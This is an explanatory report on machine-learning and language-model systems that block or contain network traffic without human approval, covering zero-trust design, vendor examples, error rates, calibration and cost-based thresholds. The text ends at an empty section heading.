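# AI models that enforce network policy without human approval: how they work and how reliable they are

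## What does an AI model decide at a network's enforcement points?

A network policy sets who may connect, which traffic may pass and which devices must stay off. Firewalls, login systems and routers have long applied such policies automatically, using rules written by people. Increasingly, a machine-learning model makes some or all of the decision. It estimates from past data how suspicious a connection looks, and the equipment admits or blocks the connection based on that estimate before any person has seen it. The models range from small classifiers that sort traffic to agents built on large language models.

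Much of the writing on these systems borrows its vocabulary from "zero trust", an approach to network security. Rose, Borchert and colleagues (2020) defined its components in *Zero Trust Architecture*, written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Older networks put their defences at the perimeter, so an attacker who got inside could move around fairly freely. Rose and colleagues compare the space behind such a checkpoint to an airport's boarding area, where everyone who has passed security is trusted. Zero trust makes that space as small as possible. A laptop is not trusted just because it is on the office network, and each session with a resource needs its own decision.

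### One request, from laptop to database

Suppose an employee with a company laptop wants to open the human resources (HR) database. A small program on the laptop, the device agent, intercepts the request and forwards it to the policy administrator, which may run on site or in a cloud service. The administrator passes the request to the policy engine, which decides whether to allow it. If the engine approves, the administrator sets up a channel between the device agent and a gateway directly in front of the database, for instance by sending an address, a port number and a session key. The agent and gateway then connect and exchange encrypted data. The connection ends when the work is done, or when the administrator cuts it because of a time-out, a failed re-authentication or some other security event.

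The device agent and the gateway form the policy enforcement point, which allows, blocks or ends connections. The policy engine and policy administrator form the policy decision point. Some products merge the engine and administrator into one service, but the engine still makes the decision and the administrator still carries it out.

Messages between these components travel on the control plane, which Rose and colleagues keep separate from the data plane, where the employee's records move. The data path may not exist until the control plane has created it. A mistaken denial from the policy engine therefore blocks the employee instead of just raising a warning, and the database appears to them to be gone.

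The engine keeps making decisions throughout a session. For NIST's 2025 practice guide, *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture*, the agency and 24 technology companies built 19 working examples in a laboratory. The guide's reference design has five steps for starting a session, followed by checks that recur until it ends. Any of those checks can lead the policy decision point to refuse a further request or end the session, so an afternoon's work in the database may involve many decisions, any of which could be wrong.

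### The trust algorithm

NIST's name for the procedure that turns information into a decision is the trust algorithm. Its inputs fall into five classes:

- the access request itself: which resource, from which application and operating-system version;
- a subject database of people and programs, with their attributes and privileges;
- an asset database holding the known state of each device, for comparison with the state the system observes;
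- the resource's own requirements, such as a second login factor or no connections from overseas addresses;
- threat intelligence, meaning feeds about current attacks and malware, usually from an outside service.

*Complying with Cybersecurity Legislation* (2026), a study of the European Union's NIS2 cybersecurity directive, still uses the five classes almost unchanged.

Trust algorithms differ in how they combine these inputs. A criteria-based algorithm has a list of conditions for each resource and grants access only if the request meets all of them. A score-based algorithm gives each input a value and a weight, adds the weighted values into a confidence level and compares it with a threshold. If the level is below the threshold, the algorithm denies the request or grants less access, such as permission to read a file but not to change it. The organisation may set the weights itself, or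 they may be part of a vendor's proprietary formula.

They also differ in their use of history. A singular algorithm judges each request by itself, which is quicker. A contextual one also considers the subject's recent behaviour, so the policy engine has to keep an ongoing record for every subject. Rose and colleagues give the example of an HR employee who normally opens 20 to 30 personnel records in a working day and then asks for more than 100. A singular algorithm could approve every request, because each may come from the right person, on the right laptop, in the right role. A contextual algorithm can detect the jump and send an alert, because a thief with the employee's password might behave this way.

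The employee might do the same in the week of an audit. The count alone cannot separate the two cases, and a person or a training procedure has to set a threshold between 30 and 100. A threshold of 50 would catch a thief who takes 60 records, but it would also catch an honest employee on a very busy day. Rose and colleagues prefer contextual algorithms where the infrastructure allows them, but they warn that repeated login prompts for normal behaviour make a system hard to use. They also expect a "tuning" phase in which the system denies some requests that it should approve.

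### Where a learned model enters

In its most limited role, a model supplies one of several inputs to an access decision. Much network traffic is encrypted, so the defender cannot read it, but its destinations, timing and similar metadata remain visible. Rose and colleagues noted in 2020 that machine learning could sort such traffic into valid and possibly malicious. The harm from a mistake depends on the trust algorithm that combines the inputs. With a weighted score, good readings on other inputs can outweigh a bad estimate from the model, but a criteria-based algorithm that treats the estimate as a condition will deny access on that estimate alone.

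A model can also produce the score. Chandrasekaran, Popoola and colleagues (2026), in *ZT-DAC*, built a system of this kind for networks of solar panels, batteries and vehicle chargers. Each request faces two stages. The first consists of written rules on roles, device health and certificates, plus a score from a fixed formula:

score = 100 × (1 − S), where S = 0.30 × request rate + 0.30 × recent denials + 0.20 × hour of day + 0.20 × address reputation

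Each term is a normalised risk reading, and the score must reach 85, so S may not exceed 0.15. This threshold is so strict that, if the readings run from 0 to 1, a request at the riskiest hour scores 80 and fails even when every other reading is 0. The recent-denials term can also compound errors, because one mistaken denial lowers the same user's score on the next attempt.

The second stage is a learned model that predicts a trust score from the attributes of the request and the requester's history. This score must also reach 85. The system recalculates it for every new request in a session and revokes access as soon as the score falls below 85. Chandrasekaran and colleagues trained the model to reproduce a reference score from another fixed calculation, which the model had no access to. Its predictions differed from the reference by about two points on average. This is a close match, but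 it doesn't show whether the reference score was a sound measure of trust.

Finally, the model can make the whole decision. Researchers have replaced access rules with random forests (large collections of decision trees) and neural networks that output "allow" or "deny". *Agentic-ZTA* (Roy, Praharaj and colleagues, 2026) goes further and puts nine language-model agents in charge of the entire policy decision point. One acts as the policy engine and calls on the others. Three "core" agents examine identity, certificates and threats, and a "deny" from any of them blocks the request. If all the core agents it consults allow the request, the policy engine agent turns to five supporting agents, which cover matters such as compliance and activity logs, and combines the assessments into a trust score weighted by the agents' confidence. It compares the score with a threshold for the relevant part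 of the network, and the enforcement point applies the decision without human intervention. Roy and colleagues argue that a compromised agent can at worst deny service and can never grant access by itself. However, one mistaken core agent can lock out a legitimate user.

A learned model also changes what people approve in advance. Whoever approved a written rule could have foreseen the blocks it causes, but the people who approved a model's training data, method and threshold may never have considered a case like the one it is scoring.

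### What the decision can trigger

"Block" covers a range of actions. From mild to severe, a model's output can lead the system to:

- ask for a second login factor, which costs a legitimate user a few seconds;
- limit the rate of requests, as Rose and colleagues suggest for a customer portal that suddenly receives a wave of traffic from unknown or outdated browsers;
- deny one request and leave the user's other access alone;
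- end a session that is already running, possibly in the middle of a task;
- disable an account, so that its owner loses every resource on every device;
- isolate a device, which is the usual form of containment: the system cuts the device off from the rest of the network to stop an attack from spreading;
- change routing or firewall rules, which can affect people who never made a suspicious request.

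The order is only approximate. A rate limit on an internet address that a whole office shares may hurt more people than the loss of one account, and isolating a payroll server is far more disruptive than isolating a spare laptop.

### Counting the errors

An automatic enforcer can fail in two ways. It can act on a false positive, denying or cutting off legitimate traffic, a legitimate user or a healthy device. It can also miss an attack by treating malicious activity as normal, which is a false negative. The counts that Chandrasekaran and colleagues give for their learned stage illustrate the usual measures.

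| | Model denies | Model allows |
|---|---|---|
| Illegitimate request | 1,948 (correct blocks) | 234 (missed attacks) |
| Legitimate request | 119 (wrong blocks) | 2,947 (correctly allowed) |

Of the model's 2,067 blocks, 1,948 were correct, a precision of 94.2%. It caught 1,948 of 2,182 real attacks, a recall of 89.3%, and wrongly blocked 119 of 3,066 legitimate requests, a false positive rate of 3.9%. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that were correct, was 93.3%. It is the least informative of the four measures because it doesn't distinguish missed attacks from wrongly blocked requests.

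The rule-based stage, by contrast, missed no illegitimate requests but denied 424 legitimate ones, a false positive rate of 14.4%. Because a request must pass both stages, a mistake by either can block a legitimate user, while an attack gets through only if both miss it. Chandrasekaran and colleagues publish counts for each stage but not the combined counts, which an operator would most want.

These figures are not a reliable forecast for a live network. Chandrasekaran and colleagues generated the requests artificially and made the illegitimate ones by introducing policy violations, so it is unsurprising that a rule checker caught them all. The table's counts add up to 5,248, the size of the whole dataset, although 70% of it was used for training, so they probably include requests the model was trained on. About 42% of the requests in the table were illegitimate. On most real networks the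 base rate, the share of events that are malicious, is far lower, which reduces precision.

### Degrees of human involvement

The same model can be harmless or disruptive depending on what happens between its output and the enforcement point. In the most cautious setups, the model only raises an alert or shows a score, and a person decides whether to act. Shadow mode, which some vendors call audit mode, is also cautious, because the model runs on live data and the system records its decisions without enforcing them. Rose and colleagues recommend something similar for new deployments, a reporting-only period in which the system grants most requests while administrators compare the logs with the intended policy. The system would still enforce basic rules during this period, such as refusing anyone who fails the second login factor.

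With an approval step, the model proposes an action, which takes effect only after a person accepts it. With more autonomy, the model's action takes effect at once and a person can undo it later, though a wrongly blocked user may have spent hours without a connection by then. With the most autonomy, nobody reviews the action unless a user complains. The last two arrangements count as acting alone, because the action takes effect before any person has approved it.

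Ordinary access decisions almost have to be made without human approval, since a policy engine that answers in milliseconds leaves no time for a person to read the request. Organisations have more choice about more drastic actions. One might let a model demand a second login factor by itself but require approval before it isolates a server. According to a January 2026 summary in the National Law Review, NIST's draft guidance on AI and cybersecurity would have organisations define who approves AI-assisted defence actions. The draft itself, *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025), warns that AI can make mistakes, give confident but incorrect answers and be open to manipulation by attackers. NIST now calls the project the Cyber SI Profile, for "Super Intelligence", and is still reviewing comments on the draft.

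The 2020 publication had already considered software that manages a zero trust network in place of a human administrator. Rose and colleagues called it an open issue how such software should prove its identity to the policy engine. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) has since proposed a NIST project on identity standards for AI agents. Rose and colleagues also warned that an attacker might trick the software into granting access. But the "biggest risk" they saw in letting automated technology configure a network and enforce its policy was error. The software may mistake harmless behaviour for an attack, or an attack for routine activity. They recommended regularly analysing mistaken decisions and retuning the system. They gave no acceptable error rate, and left each organisation to decide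 how many wrong denials and wrong approvals it would tolerate.

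## How does a model's output become a block in the time available?

How quickly a model must decide depends on whether traffic waits for its verdict. If each request has to wait, as with Cloudflare's bot scoring, any delay affects real users, so the decision must be almost instant. A model that monitors without holding up requests can take seconds or minutes, but the suspicious traffic keeps flowing in the meantime. Microsoft's automatic containment and a small experimental system for software-defined networks work this way.

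### Scoring inside the traffic path

Cloudflare says its servers stand between visitors and more than a fifth of the web. Many of its customers want to block bots, such as programs that try stolen passwords or copy a site's content.

Suppose a browser requests the login page of an online shop. The request arrives at a Cloudflare server and enters the core proxy, the program that handles all such traffic. The proxy runs each security product as a module and applies the shop's settings before fetching the page from a cache or the shop's server (Cloudflare, 2025). One module scores the request for signs of automation.

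Cloudflare does most of the work before a request arrives. It trains the model on past traffic and sends every machine in its network a feature file, which lists the traits the model uses (about 60 in late 2025). A database query rebuilds the file every five minutes so that the model can keep up with new bots. A faulty copy of the file caused a large outage in November 2025. A background program on each server also keeps running counts in memory across many requests, such as how many different browser types have recently appeared with the same attribute.

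That leaves little to do for each request. The module extracts the request's attributes, looks up the matching counts and runs the model, which estimates the probability that the client is human. Cloudflare turns this into a score from 1 (almost certainly a bot) to 99 (almost certainly a person). The module also compares the request with a database of known malicious fingerprints, and a confident match gets a score of 1 regardless of the model's estimate. Cloudflare's current documentation, *Bot scores*, labels scores from 2 to 29 "likely automated".

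A low score has no effect until a rule uses it. The shop might have written a rule that blocks login requests scoring 1 and requires those scoring 2 to 29 to pass a challenge, which lets a wrongly suspected customer through after a short delay. The proxy applies that rule. In NIST's terms, the model and the rule act as the policy engine, and the proxy is the enforcement point. The model and the proxy run on the same machine, so the decision doesn't have to cross a network.

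The proxy holds the request throughout, so Cloudflare measures the delay in microseconds (millionths of a second). Cloudflare (2020) originally allowed 100 microseconds for all bot detection. One model took less than 50, and hundreds of fixed checks took just under 20 in total. The module later exceeded this limit. After optimisation, Cloudflare (2023) measured a median of 309 microseconds, with 1% of requests taking longer than 813.

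Cloudflare also sped up a related model, which estimates whether a request carries an attack on the website's software. Correa (2025), in *How to Scale your Machine Learning Dragon!*, reported cutting its time from 1,519 to 275 microseconds. The last step, a cache that can answer 70% of requests without running the model again, cut the time from 552 microseconds to 275. Correa also put 95% of the world's Internet users within 50 milliseconds of Cloudflare's network. For a visitor at that distance, even 813 microseconds adds less than 2% to the delay.

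This time limit is far too short for a language-model agent to answer. It also leaves no time to wait for late data. In an earlier version of the bot system, Cloudflare fetched the running counts from a separate program, and some of those lookups timed out. The missing counts made wrong blocks and missed attacks more likely. Moving the data into shared memory cut the median lookup to 9 microseconds and, according to the company, made the counts available for every request.

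The shop's staff approve a score threshold rather than each block, and the model that produces the scores keeps changing. Pope's *Introducing Adaptive Intelligence* describes how Cloudflare now retrains the model continuously on live traffic and releases new versions without asking customers to choose one. Each new version first runs in shadow mode beside the current one. Engineers compare the two on measures such as how often visitors solve the challenges, since a visitor who solves one was probably a person. Cloudflare's documentation says the updates can change scores but not customers' rules. An unchanged rule may therefore block more real shoppers than it did last year, and Cloudflare advises customers to review their rules periodically.

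### Containment from outside the path

Microsoft Defender is a family of security products that collects signals from devices, user accounts, email and cloud applications. Its automatic attack disruption feature can cut off a device or account during an attack. The feature works from reports about the traffic and never delays a connection while it makes a decision.

Microsoft prepares its system much as Cloudflare does. It trains a mix of models, including decision trees, neural networks and small language models, on data from its products and on past incidents. It runs new detectors in audit mode before release, then introduces them gradually. The company says it holds containment decisions to at least 99% precision.

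Once alerts arrive, Defender goes through three stages:

- It correlates alerts from different products into one incident. An odd command on a laptop could be an administrator's work, but the same command just after a suspicious email and a strange login is harder to explain.
- It identifies the devices or accounts that the attacker controls.
- It picks a containment action and carries it out.

Defender enforces different actions in different places. To isolate a device, it uses its software on that device to block nearly all of the device's traffic. If an unmanaged device doesn't have that software, Defender can have the protected machines around it refuse its traffic. Defender can disable a compromised account in the organisation's user directory, or leave the account open and restrict what it does on protected devices.

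Customers decide in advance how much of this needs approval by setting an automation level for each group of devices. The level named "semi" is easy to misread, because attack disruption still acts without manual approval at that level, according to Microsoft's configuration guide. To exempt a group, an administrator has to select "no automated response", which Microsoft advises against for all but a few devices.

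Microsoft has published a timeline of an attack on a device at the direct-selling company QNET. A user opened a malicious file, which used a legitimate Windows program to fetch more code from the attacker's server.

| Time | Seconds since detection | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 09:23:20 | 0 | The fetched code runs, and two detection engines raise alerts within the same second |
| 09:25:02 | 102 | Defender has correlated the alerts and selects device isolation |
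| 09:25:16 | 116 | The isolation procedure starts |
| 09:25:28 | 128 | The device loses all connections except Defender's own |

Deciding took 102 of the 128 seconds, and the isolation procedure took only 12. The device stayed online the whole time, running the attacker's code. In this design the enforcement point lets traffic through until it receives an instruction, so a slow decision gives the attacker more time, whereas at Cloudflare it would make the user wait.

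The 128 seconds also exclude anything that happened before Defender's first alert. According to Microsoft's timeline, the user opened the file between 08:30 and 09:22, although a table in the same account gives the time as about 09:23:20. If the timeline is right, the attacker may have had a foothold for most of an hour before that alert.

Microsoft chose the QNET case to promote device isolation, which was then a new feature, and published a customer executive's praise alongside it. One success picked by the vendor is weak evidence of how long isolation usually takes. Microsoft also suggests that waiting for a person could have let the attacker steal credentials and gain lasting access. That is plausible, but nobody can check it because the isolation ended the attack.

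### A drop rule from traffic statistics

In a software-defined network, a central program called the controller determines how switches handle traffic by writing rules into their tables. This makes blocking easy to automate, because any program with access to the controller can have it add a rule that drops packets.

Amaral, Moro and Malheiro (2026), in *Autonomous Cyber Defense*, connected a classifier to a controller in this way. They trained it beforehand on 95 gigabytes of traffic from a university campus, including floods, network scans and normal use. They chose k-nearest neighbours from the six kinds of model their software offers. It labels a new sample according to the most similar samples in its training data, and it scored well on a very small test set.

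Every 60 seconds, a switch exports flow records, which are summaries of its traffic that show who communicated with whom, for how long, and with how many packets and bytes. The software merges records that share a source, a destination and a protocol, and calculates nine numbers for each group, such as packets per second. If the classifier labels a group as an attack, the software sends a blocking rule to the controller, which installs it in the switch nearest the attacker. That switch forwards the attacker's packets as normal until the rule is installed, then drops them without further input from the model.

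Amaral and colleagues report one run on an emulated network, in which one machine flooded a web server with connection requests. The attack started at 21:43:17, and the block stopped it 21 seconds later, at 21:43:38. The system logged 13,419 packets from the flood in that time.

The 21-second figure is uncertain because the paper gives two starting points for it. In the abstract, the count begins when the flow data became available, but in the results section it begins at the start of the attack. The difference matters because flow data is exported only every 60 seconds. If an attack begins just after an export, the classifier receives no data on it for almost a minute, and the average wait would be about 30 seconds. If 21 seconds was the full delay, the flood must have started late in an interval. An operator could shorten the interval, but this would require more processing and leave less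 data in each sample. One of the model files shown in the paper is dated September 2019, so the experiment may also be much older than the publication.

### How fast attacks move

Amaral and colleagues compare their 21 seconds with the fastest known case of an intruder moving from one machine to the next, which took 27 seconds. The comparison is loose because their classifier detected a flood, which stands out by its volume, while an intruder who logs in to a second machine with a stolen password creates no such volume. But people in this field commonly make the general argument that attacks now finish before a person can respond, so software has to act alone. Most of the figures behind this argument come from companies that sell automatic defences or help with incidents, and these companies have an interest in making attacks look fast.

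The case for blocking without human approval is strongest for denial-of-service attacks, which overwhelm a website or network with traffic. In its report on the third quarter of 2026, Cloudflare (2026) counted 18.2 million such attacks at the network layer, where the traffic is meant to clog connections and equipment, and 96% of them ended in under 10 minutes. The share was 90.6% in the first half of the year, according to the preceding edition by Cloudflare (2026), which also mentions record-breaking attacks that lasted 35 seconds. The company sees "no practical window for human intervention" in attacks this short. The disruption they cause to routing and applications may take hours or days to clear up.

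Cloudflare sells protection against these attacks, and its figures describe attacks it was already blocking. Some attackers may have given up because nothing was getting through, and would have attacked an undefended site for longer. Floods of web requests also tend to last longer than network-layer floods. In an older edition of its report, for the third quarter of 2025, Cloudflare (2025) found that 71% of web-request floods ended in under 10 minutes, compared with 89% of network-layer floods.

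The usual measure of an intrusion's speed is breakout time, the interval between an intruder's first access and the move to a second machine. CrowdStrike (2026), which sells security software, reported an average of 29 minutes for criminal intrusions in 2025 and a minimum of 27 seconds. In one intrusion, the attacker began copying data out within four minutes. A later report by CrowdStrike (2026) describes a group that stole data less than five minutes after taking over an account. In that case, cutting the account off from other machines would help only if it happened before the theft.

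Criminals who specialise in breaking into networks often pass their access to another group, which may then install ransomware. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), a report from Google's incident-response business, Mandiant, reports that the median time to this hand-off fell from more than 8 hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The first group increasingly installs the second group's tools during the break-in, so the second group can start work as soon as it connects. The 22 seconds covers only the hand-off, and ransomware may come later. Even so, defenders who used to have a working day to follow up a routine malware alert may now have very little time.

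Measured human response times are harder to find than attack times. Hacklido's *The 29-Minute Breakout* (2026), an article on a security community site, cites an old industry target of one minute to detect an intrusion, 10 to investigate it and 60 to remediate it. Real teams may well be slower, especially at night. A team that met the target would understand the intrusion by minute 11 but finish remediation long after the average intruder had moved to other systems.

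Human approval can be fast enough to contain an intruder before the average breakout, because containment doesn't have to wait for the clean-up. An analyst who approved isolation at minute 11 would be 18 minutes ahead of that average. That analyst would be far too late for a 27-second breakout, and so would Defender at its QNET speed of 128 seconds. The average also doesn't show how many intruders break out within the first few minutes, so we can't use it to work out how often human approval would come too late.

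Speed is a reason to automate, but not necessarily with a learned model. Fixed rules can be even faster, and Cloudflare's run hundreds of checks in 20 microseconds. Pope describes the company's defence against denial-of-service attacks as sampling traffic, extracting a fingerprint of the attack and distributing protections against that pattern. The case for a learned model therefore depends on attacks that rules miss. Pope argues that attackers can probe a fixed rule until they find a way around it, and that patient bots spread their requests over so many addresses that no single one looks suspicious. Pope's post announced a product built on this idea, but the argument is reasonable.

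### Decisions that can wait

Some intruders act slowly. Kutscher reports that the median intruder stayed inside a network for 14 days before discovery across all the 2025 investigations, and for 122 days in espionage cases. If a spy has been reading email for four months, an hour's discussion before cutting off a server adds little harm. Nearly all the delay was in noticing the intruder, and faster enforcement would not have shortened it. A team may even want that hour to find the intruder's other footholds.

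After an urgent containment, analysts usually have more time to decide what to do next. Defender's isolation is temporary, and analysts can release the device earlier. In the QNET case, the machine was already offline when analysts took over, so they could look for the cause without hurrying to stop the attacker. There is little risk in taking an hour to decide whether to reconnect a device, rebuild it or disable its owner's account for longer, though an innocent user also has to wait.

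Long attacks also give engineers time to intervene. The longest attack in the third quarter of 2026 from Mirai, a family of malware that hijacks Internet-connected devices, lasted 49.7 hours. Software had to handle the first minutes, but engineers then had two days to check what it was blocking and adjust the rules.

Changes to the decision system are slower still. Pope wants continuous retraining to let the model recognise a new technique in the week it appears. That leaves time for a new version to run in shadow mode for hours, and for a person to review the results, before it blocks anyone.

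## How accurate must a model be before it may act alone, and how much testing shows it?

A model's precision depends on its recall, its false positive rate and the base rate of attacks, so a model that does very well on a test set that is half attacks can be nearly useless on a network where attacks are rare.

### From error rates to precision

Let b be the base rate, r the recall and f the false positive rate. Of all events on the network, the model blocks a share b × r that are attacks and a share (1 − b) × f that are legitimate. Precision is the share that are attacks divided by everything the model blocks:

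precision = (b × r) / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Here the evidence is that the model has flagged the event.

Suppose a network carries 10 million flows a day, 100 of them malicious, and a model with 99% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate blocks every flow it flags. The model stops 99 of the 100 malicious flows but also about 10,000 of the 9,999,900 legitimate ones, so only about 1% of its blocks are correct. Its accuracy is still 99.9%, though a model that never blocked anything would reach 99.999%.

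| False positive rate | Right blocks a day | Wrong blocks a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 (0.1%) | 99 | 10,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99 | 100 | 50% |
| 1 in 1 million | 99 | 10 | 91% |
| 1 in 10 million | 99 | 1 | 99% |

The model would have to cut its false positives by a factor of 10,000 to reach 99% precision. Better recall would hardly help, because even perfect recall would add only one correct block a day.

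*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) brought this argument to intrusion detection. Axelsson imagined a small site with a million log records and two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records, so the base rate is 2 in 100,000. A detector that caught every intrusion would need a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, about 2% would be real. The journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), compared this requirement with published test results and found that several detectors had false positive rates 10 to 1,000 times too high.

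In a 1999 paper, Axelsson worried mainly that a security officer would learn to ignore the alarms. When a model acts alone, every false alarm becomes a wrong block. Axelsson also noted that researchers in 1988 had hoped for detectors that people could trust to respond unsupervised, and added in a footnote that much research was still needed.

The same effect appears in recorded traffic. *VX-One* (Santillana, 2026) puts a small neural network behind a conventional rule-based detector and estimates how the pair would perform on five days of traffic from a public benchmark. On Friday, when 41% of flows were attacks, an estimated 99.8% of the pair's detections were correct. On Thursday, when 0.5% of flows were attacks, the estimate was 55%. The false positive rate was also higher on Thursday, but the lower base rate explains most of the drop.

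Real-world base rates of attacks are hard to establish, partly because "attack" has no fixed meaning. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, studied 115 million network alerts from a US supercomputing centre. Only about 0.01% belonged to successful attacks, even though detection rules had already picked these alerts out of ordinary traffic. At least 27% came from failed attempts, so the base rate is far higher for an operator who is willing to block those attackers too. Another 49% were "benign triggers", where the rule matched correctly but the activity was legitimate.

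An operator who can't lower the false positive rate can instead restrict the model to traffic where attacks are more common. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), a paper on defences against deceptive calls, suggests limiting checks to high-value decisions for this reason. In the worked example, a lightweight filter might cut the 10 million flows to 10,000 without losing any of the 100 attacks. The same error rates would give 91% precision. The false positive rate would probably rise, though, because the legitimate flows that the filter passes to the model are the ones that look unusual.

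Waiting for a second flag before acting also helps. Each flag multiplies the odds of an attack by r/f, which is 990 here. One flag raises the odds from about 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 100, and a second independent flag would raise the probability to 91%. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes "waiting-time policies" because responding to every signal is costly when few users are attackers. But waiting gives a real attacker more time, and two flags on the same unusual backup job aren't independent.

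### What a wrong block costs

Not every action needs 99% precision. Suppose the probability that an event is an attack is p, a wrong block costs C_wrong and a missed attack costs C_miss. Blocking has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_wrong, and allowing has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Blocking is therefore cheaper when

p > C_wrong / (C_wrong + C_miss)

Suppose a missed attack does 20 units of harm. If a wrong block does 1 unit, perhaps because it only triggers an extra login prompt, the threshold is 1/21, or 4.8%. If a wrong block does 50 units, as isolating a payroll server on payday might, the threshold is 50/70, or 71%.

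The same costs show which false positive rates the example network could accept. The model's 99 correct blocks a day save 99 × 20 = 1,980. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the 10,000 wrong blocks cost 10,000 even if each is only a login prompt, so the network would be better off without the model. At 1 in 10,000, the prompts cost 1,000 and the model is worth using. If each wrong block is an isolation, at a cost of 50, the total is 5,000 at 1 in 100,000, which is still more than the model saves. At 1 in 1 million it falls to 500, and the model is worth using.

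The accuracy a model needs before it may act alone depends on the combination of action and asset. *Reconstructing False Alarm and Detection Rates in Quantum Machine Learning* (2026) likewise finds no basis for a universal acceptable false positive rate.

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the general form of the rule, which also counts the costs of correct decisions. A correct block can still leave some damage, so the threshold depends on how much damage the block prevents. If an intruder has already copied most of the data, a block might save 5 instead of 20, which raises the threshold for the login prompt from 4.8% to 17% and for the server from 71% to 91%. Similarly, if an analyst would see the alert ten minutes later anyway, C_miss is only the damage done in those ten minutes, so the case for letting a model act alone is weaker where people respond quickly.

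*From Reconnaissance to Response* (2026) applies a version of the rule to figures from a study of the casino operator MGM Resorts. Containment costs $15 million. The expected loss is $92.58 million, and multiplying it by the 73.9% chance that the attacker can exploit the weakness gives $68.4 million. The threshold is 15 divided by 68.4, or 21.9%. The denominator omits C_wrong because the company pays for containment whether or not the attack is real. In a simulated attack, the estimated probability crossed this threshold after 58 seconds. With a threshold of 17.6%, containment came after 15 seconds, so requiring more certainty also delays containment.

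Different actions on the same machine can do different amounts of harm. For *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026), an outside party rated each type of machine from 1 to 5 for confidentiality, integrity and availability. The penalty for shutting down an application is the machine's full availability rating, and the penalty for restricting its connections is half that. The evaluation applies the penalty again at every time step, so the total for a wrong block grows the longer it lasts. Weak evidence might therefore justify restricting connections for ten minutes but not shutting down an application for a day.

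Microsoft's 99% precision target for Defender is an average over many containments, so it can be met even if some individual decisions are much less certain. As a threshold for each decision, 99% would be very strict by this standard. It would make sense only if a wrong containment did 99 times as much harm as a missed one.

### When a score is a probability

The cost rule requires a probability, but many models produce scores that look like probabilities and aren't. Scores are calibrated if they match how often events turn out to be attacks, so that about 80% of events scoring 0.8 are attacks. *Risk Averse Alert Prioritization for IDS Using Subnormal Gaussian Fuzzy Models* (2026) gives the example of an isolation forest, a common method for finding unusual events. Its scores measure how unusual an event is, not how likely it is to be an attack.

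A model can rank events well and still be badly calibrated. Elkan notes that naive Bayes classifiers, a simple and widely used type, tend to give probability estimates too close to 0 or 1 even when the ranking is right. Elkan advises finding a working threshold by experiment instead of using the calculated one.

The base rate causes trouble here as well. Engineers often train a model on data with far more attacks than live traffic has, and its scores reflect the training data. Elkan proved a correction, which is easiest to follow in odds:

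live odds = odds from the score × (odds of attack in live traffic / odds of attack in training)

Suppose half the training flows were attacks and the model gives a live flow a 99% probability of being malicious, or odds of 99 to 1. Only one flow in 100,000 on the example network is malicious, so the corrected odds are about 99 to 100,000, a probability of about 0.1%. An operator who trusted the 99% score would isolate the payroll server, although a 0.1% probability is too low to justify even a login prompt.

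The correction assumes that only the proportion of attacks has changed, and that attacks and legitimate traffic each look as they did in training. In Santillana's results, the average gap between score and observed frequency was at most 0.001 when training and test flows came from a random split of the benchmark's week. It was between 0.39 and 0.45 for every supervised method when the models were trained on earlier days and tested on Friday's traffic. That day included a type of attack missing from the training data, so correcting for the base rate could not fix the scores.

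Santillana also tested the model on each type of attack after removing that type from training. On this benchmark, the part of the model that sorts flows into types classified an average of 94.5% of the unfamiliar attacks as normal traffic. For five of the seven types, its median confidence was at least 0.999. Changing the confidence threshold can't fix this, because the wrong answers are as confident as the right ones. A separate output that only distinguishes attacks from normal traffic did better on several types, but it ranked unfamiliar port scans worse than chance.

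A language model's confidence scores need the same check. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) reports a simulation in which a model isolated a user or device whenever it classified a case as malicious with enough confidence. A cut-off of 0.95 led to 14 actions a day, of which 1.3, or about 9%, were wrong. With calibrated scores, at most 5% would have been wrong. The simulation covered only two days, so the estimate is rough. Lowering the cut-off to 0.8 led to 16 actions a day, 2 of them wrong.

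*Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026) reviews earlier intrusion detectors built on transformers, the architecture behind language models. It finds that none of that work examined whether the detectors' confidence scores stay valid when traffic changes.

### Requirements that an average hides

A model can have high overall accuracy and still perform poorly on rare attacks. *When Individually Calibrated Models Become Collectively Miscalibrated* (2026) compares several ways of combining models on the benchmark that Santillana used. All the combinations reached about 99.5% accuracy, but their average recall on the rare types, such as bots and web attacks, ranged from 56% to 75%. An operator concerned mainly about web attacks could not judge a model by its overall accuracy.

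The error rate per decision also understates how likely a user is to be wrongly blocked over a day. If a user goes through 200 checks in a working day and each has an independent 0.1% chance of a wrong block, the user has an 18% chance of at least one wrong block that day.

A model should give the same verdict whenever it sees the same case. If its verdicts vary at random, an attacker can keep trying until one attempt gets through. When a model stops each attempt with 99% probability, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. Random verdicts also make it harder for engineers to reproduce a wrong block. A fixed classifier always gives the same output for the same input, but its inputs may include running counts, so a repeated request can get a different verdict if those counts have changed.

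A response-time requirement should limit the slowest decisions as well as the typical one. Santillana timed 3,000 decisions by a mid-sized version of the network. The median was 0.96 milliseconds and the slowest took only 1.06. But if one decision in 10,000 took several seconds, a test of 3,000 would probably miss it, and the example network would have 1,000 such delays a day.

Finally, the decision service has to be running. At 99.9% availability, it is down for 8.8 hours a year. If each decision needs three separate services that fail independently, each with 99.9% availability, the total is about 26 hours. If the enforcement point fails closed, meaning that it blocks everything when no decision arrives, the example network loses an average of 10,000 legitimate flows a day at 99.9% availability. The model's 0.1% false positive rate blocks the same number, so improving the model alone would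 prevent at most half of these losses.

### How many faultless trials a claim needs

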